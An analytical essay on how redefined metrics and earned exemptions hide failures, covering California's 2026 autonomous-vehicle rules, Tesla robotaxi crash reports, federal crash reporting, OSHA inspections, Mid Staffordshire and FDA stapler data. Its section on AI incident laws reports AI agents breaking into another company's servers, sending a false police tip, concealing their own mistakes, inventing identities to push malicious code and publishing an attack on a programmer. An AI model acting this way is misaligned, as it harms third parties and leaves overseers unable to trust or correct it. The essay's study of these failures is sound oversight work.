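Two companies with the same driving record could apply the same definition of a disengagement and report very different rates. Say each drives 100,000 miles with 100 takeovers, of which 10 clearly prevented a crash and the rest were precautions. A company that reports all 100 has one disengagement per 1,000 miles, while one that reports only the 10 clear cases has one per 10,000 miles and looks ten times better.

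### The April 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced these reports in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report a takeover only if the test driver acted in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of that work. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

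California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that "Disengagement reporting was removed because it did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says of the replacement metric that "Stakeholders advocated for this metric to replace disengagement reporting", and elsewhere it identifies those stakeholders as industry. The DMV received many industry comments arguing that disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the available measures, and it accepted those comments. The industry had also collectively opposed a plan to expand disengagement reporting.

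Companies asked for the change, but that doesn't make it a bad one, since they know best what their disengagement data contain. Part of the DMV's reasoning is odd, though, because it describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, when the old definition was narrower. A driver who switched the system off at the end of a shift was not responding to a failure or a danger, so on a plain reading the company didn't have to report it. Some companies may have reported such events anyway, to be safe. If so, the reports were cluttered partly because companies applied the definition differently, and the DMV could have dealt with this by clarifying the definition.

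### Cautious drivers and company judgment

The best argument for the change is that the old measure penalized companies for caution. If one company tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and another tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, the first will report more disengagements even if its cars drive just as well. A regulator that gives weight to this number encourages companies to have their drivers wait longer before taking over on public roads. The equivalent in the billing example would be asking the reviewer to object less often.

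The new definition removes that pressure because it depends on the cause of a takeover rather than on whether one was necessary, but unfortunately the company also decides what the cause was.

Suppose the car approaches a cyclist too fast and the driver brakes. Every sensor was working and the software ran as designed, but it misjudged how quickly the cyclist was moving. The old rule counted this takeover if safety required it, whatever the cause, but the new rule counts it only if the misjudgment was a malfunction. A company could reasonably say it was, because the system's performance was degraded. It could also say that nothing broke and the driver was being careful.

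The number of takeovers a company reports can depend heavily on how it reads "malfunction". Suppose that out of 100 takeovers, 10 follow a fault such as a dead sensor, 30 follow a dangerous decision by software that is otherwise working, and 60 are precautions. An honest company would have reported 40 of these under the old rule. Under the new one, it would still report 40 if it counted dangerous decisions as malfunctions, but only 10 if it counted just the faults.

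The DMV did rule out some excuses for not reporting. Companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't omit a failure because its own simulation predicts the car would have been fine without the driver. A company can list bad weather or the behavior of other road users as the cause of a failure, but it must still report the failure. A company with nothing to report must say so every month, so hiding a failure would require a false statement. The DMV can also demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a reported failure. It can ask about other incidents too, but only if it hears about them, and there may be no record outside the company of a takeover that the company has classified as precautionary.

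These counts matter for autonomy because a company that wants to expand its driverless testing, for example to new areas or higher speeds, must report its system failures from the previous year. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company also needs 50,000 test miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, in each phase before it can move to the next.

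### What California added

The DMV also introduced several new measures, and they differ in how much they rely on the company's judgment.

| Event | What the company reports | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Monthly, each takeover by a test driver in response to a malfunction | Large, because the company decides whether there was a malfunction |
| Immobilization | Monthly, each time a driverless car gets stuck, with how long it was stopped, how it was moved and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | Some |
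| Hard braking | Monthly, each time the automated system cuts speed by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second | Very little, because the car measures it |
| Crash | The full text of the federal crash report | Little beyond what the federal report already allows |
| Distance | Monthly miles in automated mode, separately for testing with and without a driver | Very little |

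From July 2026, police can also issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law. The company has to pass the notice on to the DMV, and if the officer didn't stop the car, the officer also sends the DMV a copy. This gives the state at least one source of failure reports that the company doesn't control.

While revising its draft, the DMV narrowed the hard-braking measure to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. It said that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. Both reasons are sensible, but the limit also excludes many of the streets where people walk and cycle. The DMV also dropped a requirement to describe what contributed to each braking event, because companies would have had to review the events by hand. Companies must still report what kind of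 object the car was braking for, and one of the options is "no recognized object", which should help the DMV find cars that brake for nothing.

Some interventions by test drivers may fall outside both measures and so appear in no report. Hard braking counts only if the automated system does the braking. If the software fails to notice a pedestrian and the test driver slams on the brakes, that isn't a braking event, and if the company decides nothing malfunctioned, it isn't a system failure either.

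California will probably get more information about how these cars behave than it did before, and get it more often. But its only direct count of how often people have to rescue the cars now depends on the company's view of why each rescue happened.

### Help that nobody counts

A system can also look better when its record credits it with work that people did. Suppose that, on half of the agent's hard tasks, an engineer at the billing company tells it which tax period applies before it writes the proposal. If this prevents the agent from failing on those tasks, the expected number of failures falls from 4.8 to 2.8 and the chance of passing rises to 47%. The log records 1,000 proposals by the agent but not the engineer's help.

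Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show how hard it can be to see when a remote operator has helped. The company has filed federal reports on 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Until May 2026, it redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information. After it lifted the redactions, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that a remote operator had been driving in two of them. In July 2025, a car wouldn't move and the monitor asked for support. The operator took over and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator took over a stopped car and drove it into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour.

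These two crashes count against Tesla's automated system even though people caused them, because the federal 30-second rule applies even if a person has taken over. In that sense the record makes the software look worse than it should. But the crash reports wouldn't include a remote operator who successfully steered a stuck car back into traffic, or a monitor who stopped a car in time to avoid a crash. People outside Tesla therefore know of two remote-driving crashes but not how often operators have taken over without one. If operators take over once a month, the software is doing nearly all the driving, but if they take over several times a day, the robotaxis are much less autonomous than their mileage suggests.

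California's new rules would reveal some of this help. A company whose driverless car gets stuck must report whether a remote assistant tried to move it and whether a remote driver took over. Advice that gets a car going again before it counts as stuck might still go unrecorded.

The redactions don't seem to have protected Tesla's reputation. In seven of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward at 2 miles per hour. In eight, including the two involving remote operators, the robotaxi hit something stationary, such as a chain, a curb or a parked truck. Of the other two, one involved a dog and one involved a car reversing the wrong way. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault and that Tesla had hurt itself by hiding the details. Tesla had argued that competitors could use the descriptions to assess its progress, but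 every other company operating automated vehicles under the same federal order had published theirs.

Tesla still redacts descriptions for its driver-assistance systems, where they can matter even more. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance on. Another vehicle hit each car, and both Tesla drivers died. In the public data, a car hit at 0 miles per hour on a freeway looks much like a robotaxi hit while waiting at a red light. The other driver is probably to blame for hitting the robotaxi, but to judge the freeway crash we need to know why the Tesla stopped, and Tesla redacted the description that might explain it.

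### Federal crash reports after 2025

Federal regulators narrowed their own definition of a reportable crash in 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, requires carmakers to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They no longer have to report a crash that ends only with a vehicle being towed away, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized. Tow-away crashes are still reportable for fully automated vehicles.

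The order also ended the reporting requirement for some minor crashes by fully automated vehicles. The Automotive Service Association summarized this as an end to reporting for crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, but there are exceptions. For example, companies must still report a crash that involves only the automated vehicle, such as a robotaxi scraping a pole. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the order also eliminated the one-day deadline for the most urgent reports. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and until the middle of the following month to report minor ones.

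NHTSA said that the changes would keep the safety benefits of reporting and reduce unnecessary burdens. It may be right about the burden, because many tow-aways are minor. But a car can be badly damaged without setting off an air bag, and these crashes no longer appear in the driver-assistance data. If 30 of a carmaker's 100 reportable crashes in a year were reportable only because a car was towed, its count would fall by 30% without its cars getting any safer. A valid comparison of 2024 with 2026 requires removing those crashes from the 2024 figure.

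The rest of the order is fairly hard to get around by reclassifying crashes. Companies must report a crash whoever was at fault, and even if their car allegedly contributed to it without touching anything. Because of the 30-second rule, a carmaker can't avoid reporting a crash by having the system switch off just before impact. NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on.

### First aid or injury

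American employers have faced a similar boundary for decades. They must log a work injury if it leads to medical treatment beyond first aid, lost or restricted work, a transfer to another job or a loss of consciousness. They don't log a cut that needs only a bandage. The definition is reasonable, but whether an injury counts depends partly on what a doctor or nurse decides, and an employer can try to influence that decision.

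GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialize in treating workers. More than a third said company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury out of the log but wouldn't treat it properly. About 53% had felt pressure from company officials to downplay injuries or illnesses, and 47% from workers. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until someone certified that first aid was enough.

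Rewards for a clean record seem to be part of the explanation. Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of a program at the workers' workplaces that rewarded staff for having few recordable injuries, compared with 41% of practitioners who hadn't felt pressure. The gap doesn't prove that the programs caused the pressure, since dangerous workplaces may be more likely to have both. Most practitioners also thought the programs encouraged workers to be careful.

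We can't tell from the survey what share of injuries went unrecorded, because a practitioner who treats hundreds of workers might have faced this pressure only once. About 15% thought the pressure had a major effect on the accuracy of the records, and 44% thought it had at least a minor one.

In these cases, people changed the treatment to fit the existing definition, and the worker may have been worse off as a result. The same could happen at a billing company that counted only errors that required a corrected invoice. A support clerk could send an overcharged customer a voucher instead of a corrected invoice, which would keep the error out of the count and leave the customer's tax records wrong.

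### Days that don't count

American air quality rules allow governments to exclude bad readings openly. Under the Clean Air Act, a state can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to disregard pollution from an "exceptional event", such as a wildfire or dust storm, when deciding whether an area meets federal limits. The state has to show that the event caused the high reading and that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented it.

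The exclusion makes sense for this decision, because a city can't reduce the smoke from a distant wildfire by regulating its factories, but the remaining readings understate how harmful the air was to breathe. An area just over the limit also has much more reason to apply for an exclusion than one safely under it. But the EPA decides each case and keeps the excluded readings in its database with a flag, so a researcher who disagrees can put them back. Both protections are missing when a company decides for itself that an agent's failure had an outside cause and then deletes the failure from its record.

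### What AI laws count as an incident

The two main laws on reporting incidents with advanced AI models set a high bar.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by its own model | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
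| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay |

Deception counts under California's SB 53 only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *Deviant Machines* examined 18 incidents from 2026 involving AI agents and concluded that nearly all appear to fall outside the law, though it leaves the final answer to lawyers.

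In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of another company's servers, but nobody died or was injured, so the incident doesn't fit the part of SB 53 about loss of control. It might count under the EU law if the damage to Hugging Face amounts to serious harm to property. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police probably doesn't count under either law.

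The OpenAI model that wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes comes closest to falling under SB 53's rule on deception, because it did so during training and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Even then, OpenAI would have to report it only if hiding mistakes in ordinary tasks materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to establish from one case.

Both laws mostly define incidents by the harm they cause, so they may not cover failures that a person corrects in time. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, an agent researched the people who maintained a real software project, invented several identities and used them to try to get malicious code approved. A maintainer rejected the code. If the maintainer had approved it, the result might have been a serious incident, even though the agent's behavior would have been the same.

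The bar is high because a regulator that received a report every time an agent misbehaved would have little chance of spotting the dangerous cases. But a developer can then truthfully say it has had no reportable incidents while its agents break into other companies' systems. *Deviant Machines* also found that neither law appears to cover operators. It describes an agent, whose operator was anonymous at the time, that published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The billing company, which uses an agent but doesn't develop one, would have nothing to report either.

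### Telling an honest revision from a convenient one

Definitions sometimes need to change, and a revision that makes a system look better can be honest. The most useful check is whether whoever changed the definition also recounts the old data under the new one. If the billing agent has 5 failures under the old definition and 2 under the new one, the company can publish both numbers and let its supervisor decide which matters. NHTSA's older crash reports include injuries, air bag deployments and towing, so anyone can recount them under the 2025 rules.

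California's change does worse on this test. The last annual disengagement report under the old rules would have covered the year to November 2025, and companies didn't have to start reporting system failures until 120 days after the new rules took effect. Takeovers during much of 2026 may therefore appear in neither series. A few months of reporting under both definitions would have shown how many takeovers the new definition leaves out.

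When a company chooses the change also matters. Suppose the billing agent finishes its test with 3 failures, and the company then checks whether any of the four changes in the table at the start of this section would remove at least one failure. Only about 10% of failures would survive all four changes, so the chance that no change would help is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A company that chooses after seeing the failures will almost always find a change that works, and that change will usually sound reasonable. If the company has to choose before the test begins, it can't pick the change to fit the failures.

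A company that revises the definition of failure honestly should also adjust the limit. If it stops counting the 60% of failures that its reviewer catches, a limit of 2 is far too high. Lowering the limit to 0 would return this agent's chance of passing to e^(−1.92) ≈ 15%, almost exactly what it was before the change. If the company narrows the definition and leaves the limit alone, it makes the test easier, whatever its reasons.

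Another test of a revision is whether it ever hurts the people who made it. Tesla weakened its own safety claim when it took Autopilot's highway miles out of the comparison, which makes that change easier to trust. California's rules dropped one measure that companies disliked but added several that could embarrass them, while the 2025 federal changes were mostly removals.

Whatever a company decides to count, it can keep the excluded failures in the record with a note saying why it excluded them. This would take the billing company almost no extra work, because the reviewer already writes down every proposal that needs correcting.

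## Exemptions that remove the means of checking the record

A reviewer who reads every proposal protects customers from the billing agent's mistakes and also provides most of the evidence about how often it makes them. When the company ends the review, it loses both the protection and the evidence. After that it learns of mistakes mainly from customers who complain, and a customer who pays $3 too much may never notice.

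Suppose that without a reviewer the company hears about only 20% of the agent's failures. The agent still fails 4.8 times per 1,000 tasks, but the record includes only about one of those failures. The record now looks better than it did under review, so a manager who uses it to judge whether ending the review was a good decision will conclude that it was.

The company might promise to bring the reviewer back if any block of 1,000 tasks contains more than 2 recorded failures. If every failure were recorded, this agent would exceed the limit in 86% of blocks, and at six months per block the reviewer would return after about seven months on average. When only a fifth of failures are recorded, the agent exceeds the limit in 7% of blocks and the average wait is almost seven years. The agent would have to fail five times as often, or 24 times per 1,000 tasks, before its record showed as many failures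 as a complete record would show now.

A company with a good record is checked more lightly, so fewer of its failures are found and its record stays good. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, and a single lucky pass can start it. Lighter checking also makes dishonesty less risky, because the chance of detection falls just when the company has some autonomy to lose.

A performance-based exemption, meaning lighter inspection or fewer duties in return for good recorded performance, doesn't have to remove the means of checking the record. In Harrington's model, inspectors still visit firms in the good group, but less often. In the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, physicians will still check 5–10% of renewals each month. However, checking a small sample takes longer to reveal errors. If the system gets one renewal in 200 wrong, physicians who review every renewal will see an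 error once every 200 renewals on average, while those who check 5% will see one every 4,000.

### Inspectors who read the log and left

The closest thing to a natural experiment on this loop took place in American factories in the 1980s. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had far fewer inspectors than it needed. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988) reports that the agency was responsible for about 78,000 high-hazard manufacturing workplaces but made only 7,500 targeted safety inspections in manufacturing in fiscal year 1987. Avoiding inspections of safe plants therefore made sense.

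In late 1981, OSHA told its inspectors to begin each targeted visit to a manufacturer by reading the plant's injury log and working out its lost-workday rate:

rate = 100 × (injuries in a year that led to lost or restricted workdays) / (full-time workers)

If the rate was below the national average for manufacturing, the inspector left without looking at the plant. About half of targeted safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984.

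The employer kept the log, and a small omission could be enough to avoid a full inspection. When the national average was 4.2, a plant with 200 workers and 9 lost-workday injuries had a rate of 4.5 and was fully inspected. If it left out one injury, its recorded rate was 4.0, and the inspector left without going onto the factory floor, where talking to workers might have revealed the omission.

Not every plant faced the new procedure. Some states run their own safety programs, and 13 of the 22 programs that GAO surveyed had chosen not to adopt the log check. Low-hazard manufacturers weren't subject to it either. These plants served as comparison groups for Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*. They used data on 3,059 plants that inspectors hadn't visited and asked how reported injury rates had changed after 1981:

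effect of the log check = (change at plants that could face it) − (change at plants that couldn't)

For example, if reported injuries fell by 20% in the first group and 12% in the second, the log check would account for a fall of about 8 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession that slowed production everywhere.

Ruser and Smith found, using four statistical models, that the prospect of a log check had reduced reported injury rates by 5–14%. Inspectors hadn't been to these plants, so the fall can't have come from inspectors finding hazards and making employers fix them. The injury rates came from an annual survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which doesn't reveal individual employers' answers, so plants had little reason to give false answers in the survey itself. But employers filled in the survey from their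 logs, so any injury they had kept out of the log to avoid an inspection would be missing from the survey too.

The prospect of a log check could also have made plants safer, since a manager can keep an inspector away by preventing injuries as well as by hiding them. Ruser and Smith acknowledged that some of the fall in reported injuries might reflect greater attention to safety. Reported injuries fall in either case, so their comparison can't show how much of the fall came from each.

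States also decided for themselves whether to use the log check, so the comparison groups weren't random. Officials in four of the states that declined told GAO that the check encouraged underreporting, and states that worried about this may have differed in other ways that affected their injury records. A recession could also have hit high-hazard industries harder than low-hazard ones, although comparing similar plants in different states helps with that.

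GAO described the study as evidence of underreporting of up to 7%, which is below the top of the published range. Both figures cover only the extra underreporting that the log check caused, not injuries that employers would have left out anyway. So the study is good evidence that plants responded to the exemption, but weaker evidence about how much of the response was dishonest.

### What the log check missed

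From January 1986, OSHA inspectors had to fully inspect every tenth workplace on their list, whatever its log said. This showed what they would have missed if they had left after checking the log. GAO reviewed all 148 of these inspections at eight OSHA offices and found that 26 workplaces had no log. The rest divided as follows.

| Lost-workday rate in the log | Workplaces | At least one serious violation | Five or more | Average number of serious violations |
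|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the national average | 72 | 76% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Below the national average | 50 | 60% | 16% | 2.1 |

The log was somewhat useful, since plants with low rates had fewer violations. But under the old procedure, an inspector would have left all 50 plants in the second row without inspecting them further, including the 30 with serious violations.

Those 30 plants may not have hidden anything. A missing machine guard is dangerous even if it hasn't injured anyone yet, and small plants can have lucky years. A plant with 50 workers that is twice as dangerous as average has an expected 4.2 lost-workday injuries a year. It has a 21% chance of having 2 or fewer, which would put its rate below the average and exempt it even if it reported every injury.

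More direct evidence of unrecorded injuries came from a 1987 program in which inspectors rebuilt the injury logs of about 200 workplaces in Massachusetts and Missouri from medical records, compensation reports and interviews with employees. They cited 75% of the employers for record-keeping violations, whereas OSHA's ordinary inspections that year found such violations only 8% of the time. The ordinary inspections mostly caught employers who kept no log, so someone who saw only the 8% figure would have thought that American injury logs were generally accurate.

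The rebuilt logs showed that employers had left out about a quarter of lost-workday injuries. Many of the mistakes seem to come from confusion, because 36% of employers had also recorded injuries that they didn't need to. At 9% of workplaces, though, inspectors judged that the omissions were willful, lowered the injury rate significantly or brought it below the national average. Inspections that rebuilt a log took an average of 40 hours, compared with 10 for a typical targeted inspection.

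OSHA inspectors visited one meat-packing company twice and left both times after seeing a low injury rate in its log. When OSHA fined it $690,000 for record-keeping violations in 1986, the company had not had a full inspection since 1982. It was one of nine employers that OSHA cited for significant record-keeping violations in 1986 and 1987 after previously checking their logs and skipping the full inspection.

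OSHA abandoned the procedure in stages. From April 1986 inspectors had to compare the log with other records, and from March 1988 they had to walk through the hazardous areas of every workplace they visited. The Cato Institute (1991), a think tank that wanted OSHA to end mandatory inspections, reported that the agency had dropped the procedure partly out of concern that firms were hiding injuries to avoid inspection.

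### The Voluntary Protection Programs

OSHA has another exemption with much stronger safeguards. Since 1982, OSHA has excused model workplaces from routine inspections through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), although it still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints. To join, a workplace needs a good safety system and injury rates below its industry's average. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days there, checking its injury figures, interviewing staff and walking through the site. OSHA repeats the review every three to five years for workplaces in the top tier, Star.

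GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that these safeguards were weaker in practice. Reviewers need workers' medical records to verify an injury rate, but in almost 80% of cases OSHA's regional offices hadn't obtained the required approval to see them. Among the sites where GAO had the data to compare, 35% had reported a rate that didn't match OSHA's review. One site reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. Some employees also told GAO that managers used the program's injury-rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries.

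About 12% of sites had an average injury rate above their industry's. One site's rate over three years was 10.0, compared with an industry average of 2.4. Another had exceeded its industry's average in each of the previous four years and still had Star status. These sites kept their exemptions even though they had reported their high rates, and OSHA's national office didn't check whether its regional offices had done anything about them.

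OSHA was slow to act even when workers died. GAO looked at 30 VPP sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the program until their next regular review and put 5 on conditional status for a year. Another 5 withdrew voluntarily, and investigations at the other 3 weren't finished. One of the sites that stayed had three separate fatal incidents. Another kept Star status after a fatality led to 10 violations, 7 of them serious and one for discrepancies in its injury log.

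OSHA also had its own reasons to keep sites in the program. Its national office gave each region a target for new members, and membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. When GAO asked how OSHA measured the program's success, officials pointed to members' injury rates, which were about 50% below their industries' averages. A supervisor who has promoted an exemption can come to depend on clean records almost as much as the organizations they supervise. The manager at the billing company who argued for ending review would be in the same position.

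After the audit, OSHA started annual checks of the regional files and required reviewers to compare each site's reported injury rate with what they found in person. GAO eventually closed all three of its recommendations as implemented.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) still found that 13% of members either had injury rates above their industry's average or had received citations for serious, willful or repeated violations. Most of them stayed in the program. OSHA's rules let a site with high injury rates remain for up to six years, because it could take four years to establish that the rates were too high and the site then had two more to lower them. In 38 of 63 on-site reviews, the injury rate differed by more than half from the figures in the employer's own annual reports. The auditors picked those 63 reviews themselves, so the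 share may not apply to the whole program.

OSHA replied that injury rates were only one of many factors it considered, and that a site with an above-average rate wasn't necessarily failing to protect its workers. This is reasonable, especially for small sites, where one accident can change the rate a lot. Slow removal may also make the record more accurate, because a site that can have several bad years without losing its exemption has less reason to hide an injury. But six years is a long time to leave workers without routine inspections if the high rate reflects real hazards.

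OSHA's follow-up had improved by the time the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General published *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017). Between July 2013 and September 2016, 23 of the program's 1,410 members reported a death or an accident that put at least three workers in the hospital. OSHA had followed up properly on all 23.

The auditors worried that OSHA might not have connected some accidents to the program, particularly those involving contractors. A contractor has to report an employee's death to OSHA but might not mention that it happened at a VPP site, and OSHA often couldn't make the connection itself. One site had reported that 1,478 contract workers worked more than 2 million hours there, without naming any of their employers. OSHA later obtained a list of 97 contractors. A death could therefore be in OSHA's general records but missing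 when officials decided whether the site deserved its exemption.

The program continues under a new manual, OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on June 16, 2026. The manual changes what a member's safety system must include, revises the wording on access to medical records, and adds two levels of recognition. VPP Elite requires at least 15 consecutive years of Star status (Safety+Health, *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*), and VPP Emeritus requires at least 25 (J. J. Keller, *OSHA updates VPP policy*, 2026). Both have other criteria too. The association that represents VPP members supports the new manual (Occupational Health & Safety, *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2026).

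The strength of fifteen years of Star status as evidence of safety depends on the reviews during those years. For many sites, those years include the period when reviewers usually couldn't see the medical records.

### Mid Staffordshire

Pursuing autonomy can also do damage before anyone grants it. In England, National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, could apply to become foundation trusts and govern themselves with less central control. An independent regulator, Monitor, assessed the applications.

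Monitor approved the trust that ran Stafford's hospital a month before the Healthcare Commission, which inspected the quality of care, formally began investigating it. According to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, the commission found that receptionists were deciding how urgently emergency patients needed treatment, nurses didn't know how to use cardiac monitors, and patients lay in wet or soiled sheets. Staff treated people with minor illnesses ahead of seriously ill ones to avoid breaching a four-hour waiting limit. The commission concluded that the trust had lost sight of its priorities in its drive for foundation status, and had cut already low staffing to save money.

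The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the lawyer Robert Francis, was more cautious about the cause. It blamed the suffering primarily on the trust's board, which hadn't listened to patients and staff or corrected problems it knew about. The board had also failed to tackle a culture that tolerated poor standards. The inquiry said this was partly because the board had put acceptable care behind meeting national targets for access to treatment, balancing the budget and winning foundation status.

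The effects of those three goals can't be separated. The trust had to meet the waiting-time targets and control its spending whether or not it applied for autonomy, so it might have neglected patients anyway. But foundation status gave the board an extra reason to concentrate on what assessors would measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

The inquiry also found that many outside bodies had failed to notice because they trusted good news more than bad, didn't share their concerns with each other, assumed that someone else was responsible for acting, and used standards that gave too little weight to the effect on patients. Repeated reorganizations had made these problems worse. The problems had little to do with the application for autonomy, but they made it much easier for the application to succeed.

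The trust's death rates, high since April 2003, were a serious warning sign, and nobody hid them. Monitor knew about them before it approved the application but was satisfied that they weren't a sign of poor care. Its chairman said everyone in the local health service believed the main problem was coding, meaning how the hospital classified its patients' conditions. Research commissioned by the regional health authority found little or no evidence that high adjusted death rates systematically reflect poor care.

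That research may have been right about hospitals in general, since the adjustment for how sick patients are is imperfect, but the care at this hospital really was bad. Even the Healthcare Commission had rated the quality of the hospital's services "fair" in 2006–07 and "good" in 2007–08. The commission's chief executive told HSJ that she learned only by accident, after the decision, that Monitor had been considering the trust. Monitor later changed its process to ask the commission directly for information about applicants.

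According to the inquiry, the truth came out mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining. They had seen the care themselves and gained nothing from the trust's good record.

England has since returned to earned autonomy. In 2025, the government began publishing league tables of NHS trusts and promised more freedom to the best performers. It is too early to know whether trusts will neglect care that the tables don't measure. Mid Staffordshire's death rates had been high for almost five years before the commission formally began its investigation, so a similar failure that began in 2025 could easily still be hidden.

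### Surgical staplers and deployed cars

An exemption can also hide failures by changing how organizations report them. For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers of certain medical devices report some problems in periodic summaries instead of filing a public report on each one. Doctors and researchers couldn't find the summaries in the FDA's public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that the database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while manufacturers had reported nearly 10,000 malfunctions in the summaries. The FDA ended the program that year and released the old data.

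The FDA had granted these exemptions because it considered the problems well understood, not to reward good safety records. But the effect was similar to that of an exemption earned by a clean record. A surgeon who checked the database would have found few reports of problems with staplers, with no way of knowing that most of the reports were somewhere else.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) explains that under the state's old rules for driverless cars, companies had to report disengagements during testing but not for cars operating under deployment permits. The 9 million miles in the title were all test miles. The public could therefore follow a company's disengagements while the state was deciding whether to trust its cars, but not once the cars were in commercial service, when the company had the most autonomy.

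The gap had an innocent explanation, since a disengagement usually requires a test driver who can take over, and a driverless taxi doesn't have one. The billing company faces the same difficulty once it has dismissed its reviewer. The solution is to count something else. The DMV's proposed replacement measures, which track system failures, stuck vehicles and mileage, applied to deployed cars as well as test cars.

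### Inspections that made workplaces safer

The case against these exemptions is stronger if inspections prevent harm as well as reveal it. The best evidence again comes from OSHA. In 1999 it switched from targeting whole industries to targeting individual workplaces. Employers reported their injury rates each year, and OSHA put workplaces with rates above a cutoff on a list for inspection.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is probably much like one with a rate of 14.9, but if the cutoff is 15, only the first goes on the priority list. Many workplaces on the list never got a visit, so they divided one jump by another:

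effect of an inspection = (jump in later injury rate at the cutoff) / (jump in chance of inspection at the cutoff)

Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection under the plan by 22.7 percentage points. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers in the following year, a reduction of 20%. The estimate covers injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer.

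But employers reported these injuries themselves. After an inspection, they might have started hiding injuries to avoid another visit, which would have made the inspections appear to work when they hadn't. Li and Singleton cite Ruser and Smith on this danger and give four reasons to doubt that it explains their result.

| Reason | How much it helps |
|---|---|
| Employers reported their rates before OSHA set the cutoff | They couldn't aim for an exact number, but they still knew that a lower rate was safer |
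| Reported rates showed no pile-up just below the cutoff | This counts against precise manipulation, but an employer who cut every rate by a tenth wouldn't leave a pile-up |
| Inspectors audited earlier injury records | An employer who had just seen an audit had reason to expect another |
| Inspectors who returned within a year rarely found record-keeping violations, citing 0.32% of workplaces above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below | The two groups were almost identical, but routine inspections can miss most bad records |

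The last reason would be more convincing if the returning inspectors had rebuilt the logs, as in the 1987 program. Still, underreporting could explain the result only if inspections led employers to hide many more injuries soon after an inspector had audited their records. That seems less likely than a real improvement in safety.

Li and Singleton describe a randomized study by Levine, Toffel and Johnson that avoids some of the other difficulties. It looked at 409 workplaces in high-risk California industries, where inspections were assigned at random. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable effect on employment, sales or firm survival.

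Several earlier studies compared workplaces that OSHA inspected early in the year with those it inspected later, and most found no effect on injuries. These studies may underestimate the benefit of inspections, because OSHA tended to visit the more dangerous workplaces first. A 2016 report that applied the cutoff method to a single year of data found a small and statistically insignificant effect, and Li and Singleton got the same result when they restricted their own data to that year. Even in their main result, the effect lasted only one year, didn't extend to other measures of injury, and was clearest in manufacturing.

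Inspections probably prevent some injuries, at least in dangerous industries, but the benefit may not last without further visits. Exempting a workplace for years gives up that benefit.

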